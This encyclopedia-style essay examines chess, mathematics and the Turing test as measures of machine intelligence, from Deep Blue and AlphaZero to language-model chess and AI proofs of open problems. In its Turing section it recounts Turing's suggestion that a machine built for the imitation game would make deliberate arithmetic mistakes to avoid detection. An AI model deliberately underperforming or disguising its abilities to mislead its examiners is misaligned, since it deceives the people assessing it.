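# Chess, mathematics and conversation as tests of machine intelligence, and why they break down on new kinds of machine

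## What a test of machine intelligence assumes

Tests of machine intelligence are tasks that people set a machine to judge whether, or how well, it thinks. The three with the longest history are chess, mathematics and conversation. All three are behavioural tests, in which the examiner judges only the machine's output, not how the machine produces it. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave this idea its best-known form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of how a machine would do in a guessing game he called the imitation game.

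### The imitation game

The game begins with a man and a woman in a separate place from an interrogator. They communicate by typed messages so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator knows the two players only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. She can say that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing. A machine then takes the man's place. In the version most people know today, the interrogator talks to a computer and a human and has to say which is which.

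It is not clear what counts as passing Turing's test. Turing first asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often with the machine as with the man and the woman. Later in the paper he forecasts that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Many writers have since treated this forecast as the pass mark. Diane Proudfoot, in her 2024 entry on the Turing test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists both rules and a third, under which the machine must convince interrogators more often than chance would. A machine that interrogators take for the human being in 35 games out of 100 would pass by the forecast but fail by the chance rule.

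Turing proposed a game instead of a definition of thinking. People who disagree about what thinking is can still play the game and count the results. He feared that trying to define "machine" and "think" by their ordinary use would lead to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, and he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In a 1952 BBC broadcast, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, he said that if he had to define thinking he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head", and that he saw no need for people to agree on a definition.

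The game is also broad, since questions and answers can draw on almost any field. Turing's sample dialogue covers three. The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines to write, then sets a sum and a chess endgame, which the witness solves with a rook move that gives mate. The answer to the sum comes after half a minute and is a hundred too low, perhaps on purpose, since Turing later explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

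Turing treated a pass in the imitation game as evidence of thinking, but did not treat a failure as evidence against it. He granted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does, and that such a machine could fail. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. As Proudfoot puts it, playing well is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so the game cannot be a definition of thinking.

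That leaves open why a pass should be sufficient. Proudfoot sets out three readings of the test. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On another, a machine thinks if the people who play against it respond to it as a thinking thing. On the inductive reading, success in the game is evidence that the machine reproduces or imitates whatever does the thinking in a human brain. Only the inductive reading treats a pass as evidence of something beyond the game, and people have mostly interpreted chess victories, proofs and examination results in this way too.

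### From a task to an ability

Put in general form, the inductive reading is a short argument:

1. Among people, those who can do task T also have a broad ability C.
2. This machine does T.
3. So this machine has C.

Testers of machine intelligence use performance on a task, such as a strong game of chess, a hard proof or an hour of good conversation, to infer intelligence, reasoning or understanding. Psychologists call a general ability of this kind a construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and the tester has to infer it from performance. Showing that the machine performed the task is often the easiest step, because anyone can watch the match or check the proof. But concluding that the machine has the ability also requires assuming that the performance and the ability go together in this machine as they do in people. This assumption is easy to miss because examiners never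 have to state it when they test people.

People learned the first step from experience with other people, as the history of intelligence testing shows. The American psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recall that psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, because its scores tended to agree with teachers' views of the same children. If they hadn't agreed, psychologists would have dropped the scale, as they had dropped reaction time and other measures. Later, psychologists came to trust the scale over the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgement. At both stages, all the evidence came from children. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and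 in 1955 limiting the definition to people hardly seemed restrictive.

The rule holds among people because of what people are like. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) identifies two assumptions that examiners make about human candidates: that they cannot have memorised vast collections of text related to the questions, and that those who answer correctly can apply their understanding to new situations. Both assumptions are fairly safe for a student in an examination hall. They need not hold for everything that can answer questions, and Mitchell judged in 2023 that neither yet suited AI systems.

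Statisticians say a rule is used out-of-sample when it is applied beyond the cases it came from. They include fresh cases of the same kind, which are much less dangerous, but here the term means cases unlike the original ones. Suppose somebody measures the feet of all the pupils in a primary school and then tests their reading. Bigger feet will reliably go with better reading, because older children have both, so shoe size helps to guess the reading level of a pupil whose age is unknown. The rule is worthless for the teachers, whose feet stopped growing long ago. Nothing in the pupils' results would reveal this, and testing ten thousand more pupils would only make the rule look firmer. To find the fault, one would have to know why the rule held for the pupils or test some adults.

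Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that psychologists calibrate their tests on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89 for one personality test, and that a score from outside this population, such as a machine's, may not carry its usual meaning. They compare giving human tests to machines to strapping a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

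The comparison with a robot arm is a little too strong, because everyone knows that a robot arm has no pulse, whereas whether a machine can reason is in dispute. Mitchell's write-up of a 2025 talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, offers a better one. A baby and a monkey can wear what looks like the same smile, but the baby is probably happy and the monkey is terrified. The monkey's expression does reflect an emotion, though not the one a human observer expects. Similarly, using a test out-of-sample doesn't make its conclusion false. The machine may have the ability, lack it, or have something else that produces the same answers, and we cannot tell which from data about people.

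### What one expects beforehand

A test of a person is convincing largely because of what the examiner already believed. Such a belief is called a prior, meaning what one expects, and how strongly, before seeing new evidence. When a stranger sits down to play chess, her opponent already assumes that she can follow a story, learn a new card game and find her way home, because nearly all adults can. If she then plays well, her opponent adds only a little to what he already believed about her abilities.

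Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, uses pain to make the same point. When a person complains of pain, the listener relies on far more than the words to infer that the speaker is in pain. The speaker has a nervous system, a body that can be injured, a childhood in which he learned what the word means, and the same evolutionary history as the listener. Each of these supports the inference separately. A machine has none of them, so the inference has to rest on its behaviour alone.

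Priors about machines can mislead in the opposite direction, and Turing saw this early. He thought that most people who said a machine could never do this or that were generalising from the machines they had met. They had seen thousands, each of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and they took these for necessary properties of machines as such. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. To expect that a new machine will be narrow because the old ones were is the same kind of mistake as to expect that it will be versatile because people are. (How much a given prior should change the weight of a pass is a question for the probability calculus.)

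### Three claims on one score

Today the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Someone who cites a system's very high score on a mathematics benchmark may be claiming that the system solves problems of this kind, that it will also do well at other tasks, such as checking an engineer's calculations, or that it has an ability, such as reasoning, which explains the score. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe the gap between the first and last claims when they ask whether strong results in mathematics show broad reasoning ability or just skill at taking mathematics tests.

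Each claim needs its own evidence, and psychologists worked out most of what is needed in the 1950s. To support the claim about the task itself, the questions have to be a fair sample of the problems the tester cares about. To support the claim about other tasks, the tester has to measure performance on those tasks too and check whether the scores correlate. For this second claim, the test's appearance hardly matters. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may predict something the employer does care about.

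The claim about an ability is harder to support, because no one can measure the ability directly and compare it with the score. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl explain how to investigate it with an invented example. Scores on some test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology examination. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation at all.) Someone can use X to predict sweating without interpreting the score further. But anyone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. So the investigator collects more results and finds that X correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers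 think he is, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation. The whole pattern of results supports the claim about anxiety, including the near absence of some correlations that could have appeared.

Researchers can check AI benchmarks in similar ways. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether models that rank high on tests of common sense also rank high on other tasks that require inferences about beliefs, intentions and emotions. Comparing rankings alone would not be enough, because large models may do better at everything, just as older children both have bigger feet and read better. Two tests could then agree without having anything special in common. The study therefore also removes the part of the scores that model size, model family and results on unrelated benchmarks can explain, and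 checks how much agreement remains.

Asking more questions of the same sort does not solve this problem. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Suppose an emerald counts as "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue, and the two descriptions differ only for emeralds not examined before that date. Benchmark results also fit more than one description, and the alternatives are much less contrived. A system that answers a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions when the relevant text is supplied, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every correct answer, but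 they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law and the system has to find the sources itself.

Establishing the most ambitious claim also does not establish the others. Reynolds notes that even good evidence for an ability in a model does not show that a product built on that model will work in a law office, with other software around it and people checking the output. A firm that wants to know only whether the product works there can test that directly, without settling whether the model reasons.

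None of the three claims is about whether a machine is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be one, or whether it feels pleasure or pain. One can examine all three without settling that question. Turing likewise admitted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but did not think that anyone had to solve the mystery before dealing with his own question.

### Programs for one task and language models

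The claims people are tempted to make about a machine depend on what kind of machine it is. A traditional chess program contains the rules of chess, a method of searching through possible moves and a way of judging positions, and it can do nothing but chess. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that an automatic training process adjusts. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They don't design it specifically for chess or law, but anyone can give it problems in either because it works in ordinary language.

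*Just aware enough* (2026) reports a rule of thumb from the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo that specialised systems should be judged by their tasks and more general ones by their abilities. According to Konigsberg, researchers used to follow roughly the first half of this rule. They judged a chess program by its playing strength and a theorem prover by its theorems, and would not have combined chess ratings and proof counts into a measure of intelligence. That history is a little too simple, because people often take good play at a game such as chess as a sign of intelligence, and a program that plays well as a step towards intelligent machines, as Cohn observes in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, an OECD chapter on how researchers test AI.

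Language models have made the second claim easier to check. Anyone who wondered what else a chess program could do had to reason by analogy with human players, whereas testers can give a language model the other tasks and look at the results. But they can try only so many tasks, and they usually still base their expectations about the rest on what people can do.

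## Chess as a test of intelligence

People judged machines by their chess long before anyone built a computer. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen presented the Mechanical Turk, a figure in a robe and turban that moved chess pieces with a jointed arm. Its owners exhibited it for 84 years, and it beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. Spectators who took its good moves for the work of a mind were right, because a human player was hiding inside, as Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), a history of computer chess.

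### Why researchers chose chess

In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He chose the game partly because its rules and goal are sharply defined and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. His larger reason was that most people believe chess requires thinking. If a machine played it well, he argued, they would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they mean by thinking.

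In 1958 Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, three American pioneers of artificial intelligence, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger quotes the remark from a 1973 text, but it first appeared in their 1958 paper.) They were inferring an ability, something close to the whole of intelligence, from success at one task.

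Chess also had a scale for measuring skill. The Elo system, which the US Chess Federation had adopted by the 1960s, gives each player a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict how they will score against each other. A player rated R has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)) against an opponent rated S, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player who is 200 points stronger should score about 76 per cent, and one who is 400 points stronger about 91 per cent. Players rated above 2000 usually count as experts and those below 800 as beginners. Programmers could enter a machine in tournaments and track its progress by its rating, while colleagues working on language or logical deduction had no comparable measure.

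Checkers and Go also have clear rules, but Ensmenger argues that chess became the test of machine intelligence because it already had ratings, tournaments, a written notation that a computer could easily store, and books full of analysed games. Many players were also used to facing opponents they couldn't see, because they played by post.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the boldest form of this expectation in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs that could beat anyone might exist, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. One of them might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The guess was unusually easy to refute,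 since one unbeatable program that could only play chess would be enough.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. It won two games, lost one and drew three, for a score of 3½ to 2½.

Deep Blue searched a game tree, which starts from the position on the board and branches into the moves the program could make, then into the opponent's replies, and so on. Programmers call a single move by one side a ply. In principle a computer could follow every branch to the end of the game and work backwards to the perfect move. But with about 38 legal moves at each ply and 84 plies in an average game, the number of possible lines of play is 38 to the power of 84, which has 133 digits. So the program has to stop at some depth and estimate how good each position there is.

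The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. A simple one counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has lost a bishop and captured a rook, and nothing else is missing, the position scores +2. Better functions also add points for features such as control of important squares.

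The program applies this formula only at the ends of the branches. It fills in the rest of the tree with a rule called minimax, which assumes that White always picks the branch with the highest number and Black the one with the lowest. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Suppose White can choose between moves A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each:

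| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +4 | +3 |
| B | +1, skipped, skipped | at most +1 |
| C | +6, +2, skipped | at most +2 |

The program scores all three replies to A. Black would choose the one that leaves White with +3, so A is worth +3. Then it looks at B and finds a reply that leaves White with only +1. It can drop B without scoring the other two replies, because Black would choose one of them only if it left White with even less. C looks promising after the first reply, but the second brings it down to +2, so the program drops it too. It plays A after scoring six positions, and would have chosen the same move after scoring all nine.

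The saving grows quickly with depth. A tree four plies deep with 38 moves at each ply has about 2.1 million end positions. If the program looks at the best move first at every branch, it has to score only 2,887 of them. No program can identify the best moves in advance, but even a rough guess at the order helps a great deal.

Deep Blue ran this kind of search on 30 processors with 480 chips designed for chess, and examined 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at 2 a second. Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves ahead. Programmers call any such limit a horizon, because the program can't detect a disaster even one ply beyond it. Faster hardware allows a deeper search, so programs of this type became stronger with each new generation of computers, even when nobody had added any new chess knowledge.

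### What Deep Blue did without

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his review after Kasparov had won an earlier match against Deep Blue in 1996. He noted that Deep Blue could produce extraordinarily good moves but do nothing else. It had no idea of poetry, and it couldn't learn or think abstractly. It couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out that a bishop on a black square would never stand on a white one, as anyone who knows that bishops move diagonally can.

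A person can't become a strong player in this way. Someone who examines two positions a second has to know which few moves deserve attention. Research that Ensmenger cites suggests that people rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely mostly on recognising patterns. They learn those patterns from games, books and teachers. Someone who can learn chess like this can learn many other things, so playing chess well is a sign of wider abilities in a person. Deep Blue didn't have to learn any of this, because its programmers had put the necessary chess knowledge into it.

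Deep Blue's search did resemble the way people play. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the search function of a chess program as a simulation of the look-ahead that many players do in their heads. Minimax also works for other games in which both sides see the whole board. But for Deep Blue to play even checkers, its engineers would have had to give it new rules, a new evaluation function and probably new chips.

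In 1996, the year of the first match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter had taken the second of Shannon's two options, which was to narrow the concept of thinking. Some critics regard this as changing the rules after losing.

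Davis thought that Hofstadter had been wrong about chess programs but right about something deeper. In Davis's account, Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, find the machine's weaknesses and steer play towards them. A year later this was no longer enough to win. Davis had allowed for that, and held that a reasoner who can abstract could still adapt and create in ways that Deep Blue could not. This is plausible, but it means that winning at chess never tested abstraction in a machine that could search fast enough.

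In 1958, Newell and Simon wanted a chess program to make good moves for the right reasons, a condition that would have excluded Deep Blue. They valued computer chess as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought. No one can tell from a tournament result whether a program makes its moves for the right reasons.

### Chess skill and general ability in people

Deep Blue's victory left open how well chess skill indicates intelligence in people. Employers once relied on that link. Ensmenger reports that computer companies in the 1950s and 1960s took an interest in chess as a sign of programming talent, and that a 1965 article on choosing staff advised managers to look for chess players.

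*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 19 studies with 1,779 participants. It covered four broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and speed of processing. Their average correlation with chess skill was 0.24. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variance in chess skill associated with differences in ability, which is about 6 per cent.

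The researchers later found that they had misapplied a formula for studies that measured the same people several times. *Corrigendum to "the relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill"* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2018) lowered the average correlation to 0.22, or about 5 per cent of the variance. The correlations with reasoning and memory remained statistically significant, but those with acquired knowledge and speed did not. On a scale like that of IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.22 means that a player one standard deviation above average in chess should score, on average, about 3 points above the average player.

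In the original analysis, the correlation between reasoning and chess skill was stronger among young players (0.32) than adults (0.11), and among unranked players (0.32) than ranked ones (0.14). Cognitive ability may matter more while people are learning than after years of practice. But all the adults in these samples were ranked and most of the young players were not, so the data can't separate the effect of age from that of skill.

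These figures probably understate the link in the general population, because correlations shrink when the people in a sample are similar. The ranked players were fairly close in strength, and in the five studies that reported a full IQ the average was 120.5, well above the general average of 100. Even with a generous allowance for this, chess skill is a poor guide to how one player's general ability compares with another's.

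The weak correlation does not refute Hofstadter's reasoning, because he had a different kind of ability in mind. Correlations measure differences between people, so an ability that everybody has can't correlate with anything. The expectation that misled people about chess machines came mostly from abilities that nearly all adults share, such as holding a conversation, which nobody studying chess players would have thought to measure.

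### AlphaZero's route

After 1997, researchers turned to Go, which has so many possible moves each turn that minimax is of little use. Plaat describes how they redesigned game programs in stages. From 2006, programs sampled possible lines of play, whereas minimax tries every move. Later programs used neural networks trained to judge positions. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one.

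DeepMind brought the approach back to chess in 2017 with AlphaZero. The company gave it the rules but no human games, opening books or piece values. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, reflecting how promising it looks, and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, the program follows lines of play that the network rates highly or that it has explored little. The network estimates the outcome from the last position in each line, and the program scores each move by averaging the estimates from the lines that include it. It then normally plays the move it has explored most.

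The program learns by playing against itself. After the games, an automatic process adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the moves the search preferred and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network guides the search better, and the network can learn more from the games this better search produces. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. It still beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs of the time.

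AlphaZero plays more like a person than Deep Blue did, in that it learns its judgement from experience and concentrates on a few promising lines. Shannon preferred selective programs of this kind in 1950 because he thought they were closer to human play. AlphaZero's learning method is also more general, since it produced strong players of Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and whatever the chess network may represent internally, it couldn't talk about poetry any more than Deep Blue could. Brute-force search therefore can't fully explain why chess machines were narrow.

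### Language models at the chessboard

Large language models come closer to the program that Hofstadter imagined, because they can play chess and discuss poetry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Language models' results at chess have been uneven, although a person with such scores would seem very likely to play competently.

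OpenAI's o3 won a chess exhibition that the competition platform Kaggle held for eight language models in August 2025. According to organisers quoted by the news site Chessdom, the models received only text, with no chess software and no check that their moves were legal. Language models sometimes attempt illegal moves, which people who know the rules seldom do. By early 2026, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings, and their written reasoning referred to ideas such as pawn structure and king safety.

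Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed a separate leaderboard of 265 models in April, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 1869 Elo. An Elo rating only measures a player's strength relative to a group of opponents. A human rated 1869 would be a strong club player, but a model's rating can be compared with human ratings only if the group includes opponents whose strength against people is known.

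The results in *ChessArena* (2026) were much poorer. It tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. Some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. But after a small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on chess, it played almost as well as much larger ones. Weak play therefore partly reflects what a model was trained on, and newer models may do much better than these 13.

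Puzzles allow a more direct comparison with people. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a benchmark of 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, generated them by playing six random moves for each side and then letting Stockfish play on at varying strengths, so that no model could have learned the positions from a book. It also removed puzzles whose answer was an obvious capture. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent of them.

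Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75 per cent right, and the other three between 40 and 50 per cent. Epoch later found that AI models scored on average 5.4 percentage points lower on this sample than on the full set, so the gap in 2025 between the models and the best players was, if anything, larger than the raw scores show. Five people are too few for a precise human standard, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the 2025 result is the reverse of Deep Blue's, because models that could discuss almost any subject found fewer of the right moves than a good club player.

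Queen, a language model that Princeton University researchers released in October 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell from the outside where playing strength comes from. It names a move and gives reasons for it, and it rates 2697, which is grandmaster level. But it contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, and this network alone rates 2987. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 84 per cent against Queen. Without the network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games, as Novaknown reports in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026).

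The low rating shows that Queen's strength depends on the chess network. A tester who saw only the moves and the fluent explanations could not have known this. Putting the network's judgement into words is also an achievement, but a different one from finding the moves. The rating doesn't measure how well a language model of this size could play if someone trained it to play alone.

### What chess research taught

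In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended the computer time he spent on chess by calling the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity from drosophila, a fruit fly that breeds quickly in the laboratory, and their findings apply to other animals. Chess was likewise supposed to be a small, convenient problem that would teach researchers about intelligence in general.

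John McCarthy, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, thought computer chess had mostly failed to teach researchers about intelligence. After Deep Blue's victory, he wrote that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time from 1910 breeding fruit flies for races. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

Ensmenger explains that minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and that it improved automatically with the hardware. The rating scale and tournaments that had made chess attractive as a test rewarded any method that won. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective methods that Shannon had thought more intelligent. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory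 about computation or the mind.

Work on computer chess taught researchers that a task that seems to demand thought may be solvable with very little of it. They also learned, partly by comparing people with the machines, that human chess is more complicated than the pioneers had supposed and depends heavily on perception. The work also produced better practical techniques for searching large trees, though these were of limited use for problems that don't resemble games.

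In 2011, when the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, Ensmenger wrote that biologists had found new uses for the fruit fly in studying wild populations, but that computer chess had found no comparable second use. AlphaGo and AlphaZero have since weakened that part of his verdict. Their combination of search, learned judgement and self-play came from research on board games, and Plaat credits learning by self-play with later breakthroughs in poker and the video game StarCraft, where players can't see everything their opponents have.

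## Mathematics as a test of intelligence

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that proved theorems two years before they praised chess as the supreme intellectual game. The program, the Logic Theorist, first ran in 1956. Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, a three-volume work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. They gave the program the book's axioms and then the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 to prove, in order. It proved 38.

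### Searching backwards from a goal

The theorems in that chapter are about sentences that contain words such as "or" and "implies". The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the sentence it had to prove. It first tried to turn an axiom or an earlier theorem into that sentence by substituting one expression for another. If this failed, it looked for a different sentence whose proof would be enough. For example, if the goal was "p implies r" and the program already had the theorem "p implies q", it could take "q implies r" as its new goal.

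The proof of "p implies p" is a very short example. An earlier theorem states that p implies "p or p". The new goal is then to prove that "p or p" implies p, which is an axiom, so the proof is complete. On harder theorems, most of the new goals did not lead to a proof, and the program went back and tried others.

The Logic Theorist's makers knew of a surer method, writing out every possible proof in turn until the right one appeared. They called this the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who type at random until they have reproduced all the books in the museum, and rejected it because it would take far too long. They wanted to learn how a mathematician finds a proof without knowing beforehand whether one exists, and they offered the program's rules of thumb as part of a theory of how people solve problems. Newell and Simon spoke at a symposium at MIT on 11 September 1956. Konigsberg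 recounts that the psychologist George Miller later chose that day as the symbolic start of the cognitive revolution, when psychologists went back to studying what happens inside the mind.

Simon and Newell made stronger claims outside their technical papers than in them. In 1958 they wrote that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, but no computer did so in that time.

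By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had a program that proved all of the more than 200 theorems of this kind in the book's first five chapters, in less than three minutes of computing. It broke each theorem mechanically into simpler parts until there was nothing left to prove, a procedure that always works for logic this simple. Wang had not tried to imitate people, yet his program did better than the Logic Theorist, which made it harder to take the Logic Theorist's 38 proofs as a sign of humanlike thinking.

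### Why a proof stands whoever wrote it

The theorems these programs prove are true, whatever one thinks of the programs. Each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a reader can check the proof without knowing who wrote it or how. By contrast, a judge may misread a conversation, and a chess rating depends on the opponents. A correct proof shows that the system solved the problem, so people can disagree only about what else the system can do.

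Long proofs exhaust human readers, and mathematicians increasingly leave the checking to computers. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and Mathlib is a large shared library of definitions and theorems in it. In Lean, a proof that p implies q is a function that takes a proof of p and returns a proof of q. Here is a complete proof:

`example (p q : Prop) (h : p → q) (hp : p) : q := h hp`

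The brackets list what the author may assume: two statements p and q, a proof h that p implies q, and a proof hp of p. The claim, q, comes next, and its proof, after the := sign, applies h to hp. If the author had written `hp h` instead, Lean would have rejected the proof, because hp is not a function that accepts h. A small program called the kernel checks every step in this way, even in a proof with millions of steps.

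Checking a proof in Lean is much stricter than asking a second language model whether an argument looks convincing, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. But people still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### From school exercises to open problems

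In 2021 OpenAI researchers released GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 word problems that a good middle-school pupil can solve with basic arithmetic. A version of GPT-3 they had trained on such problems solved about a third. Two years later GPT-4 solved 92 per cent, although leaked or reworded questions make scores like this hard to interpret.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder contest for school pupils, gives them two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth 7 points. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and within the time limit. Both solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, which a few pupils solved.

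Olympiad contestants know that a talented teenager can solve every problem in an afternoon, but mathematicians working on an open problem have no such assurance. An early large trial used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve them. By late May 2025, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results.

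The problems soon became more famous. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its language model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when one can reverse a calculation made with polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof.

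### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The official wording accepts a proof either that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, or that some flow breaks down even though any force acting on it is smooth.

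OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's own account of how its agents proved the second answer. On 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents at once, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown.

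Nearly 100 agents then surprised the staff by solving an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can produce a singularity. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and switched to a further trained version of the model as soon as they had one.

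The successful group had about 10,000 agents and had received ideas in this way. It reached its solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The flow it found is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up while it shrinks, so its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The Lean version proves the theorem but does not show that the written proof is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's two versions do not correspond (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A reader who wants to learn from the written proof why the fluid breaks down therefore cannot rely on the Lean check, which verified a different argument.

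The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model produces), roughly as much text as a million books. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have spent 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The true figure is probably lower, because staff moved agents during the search.

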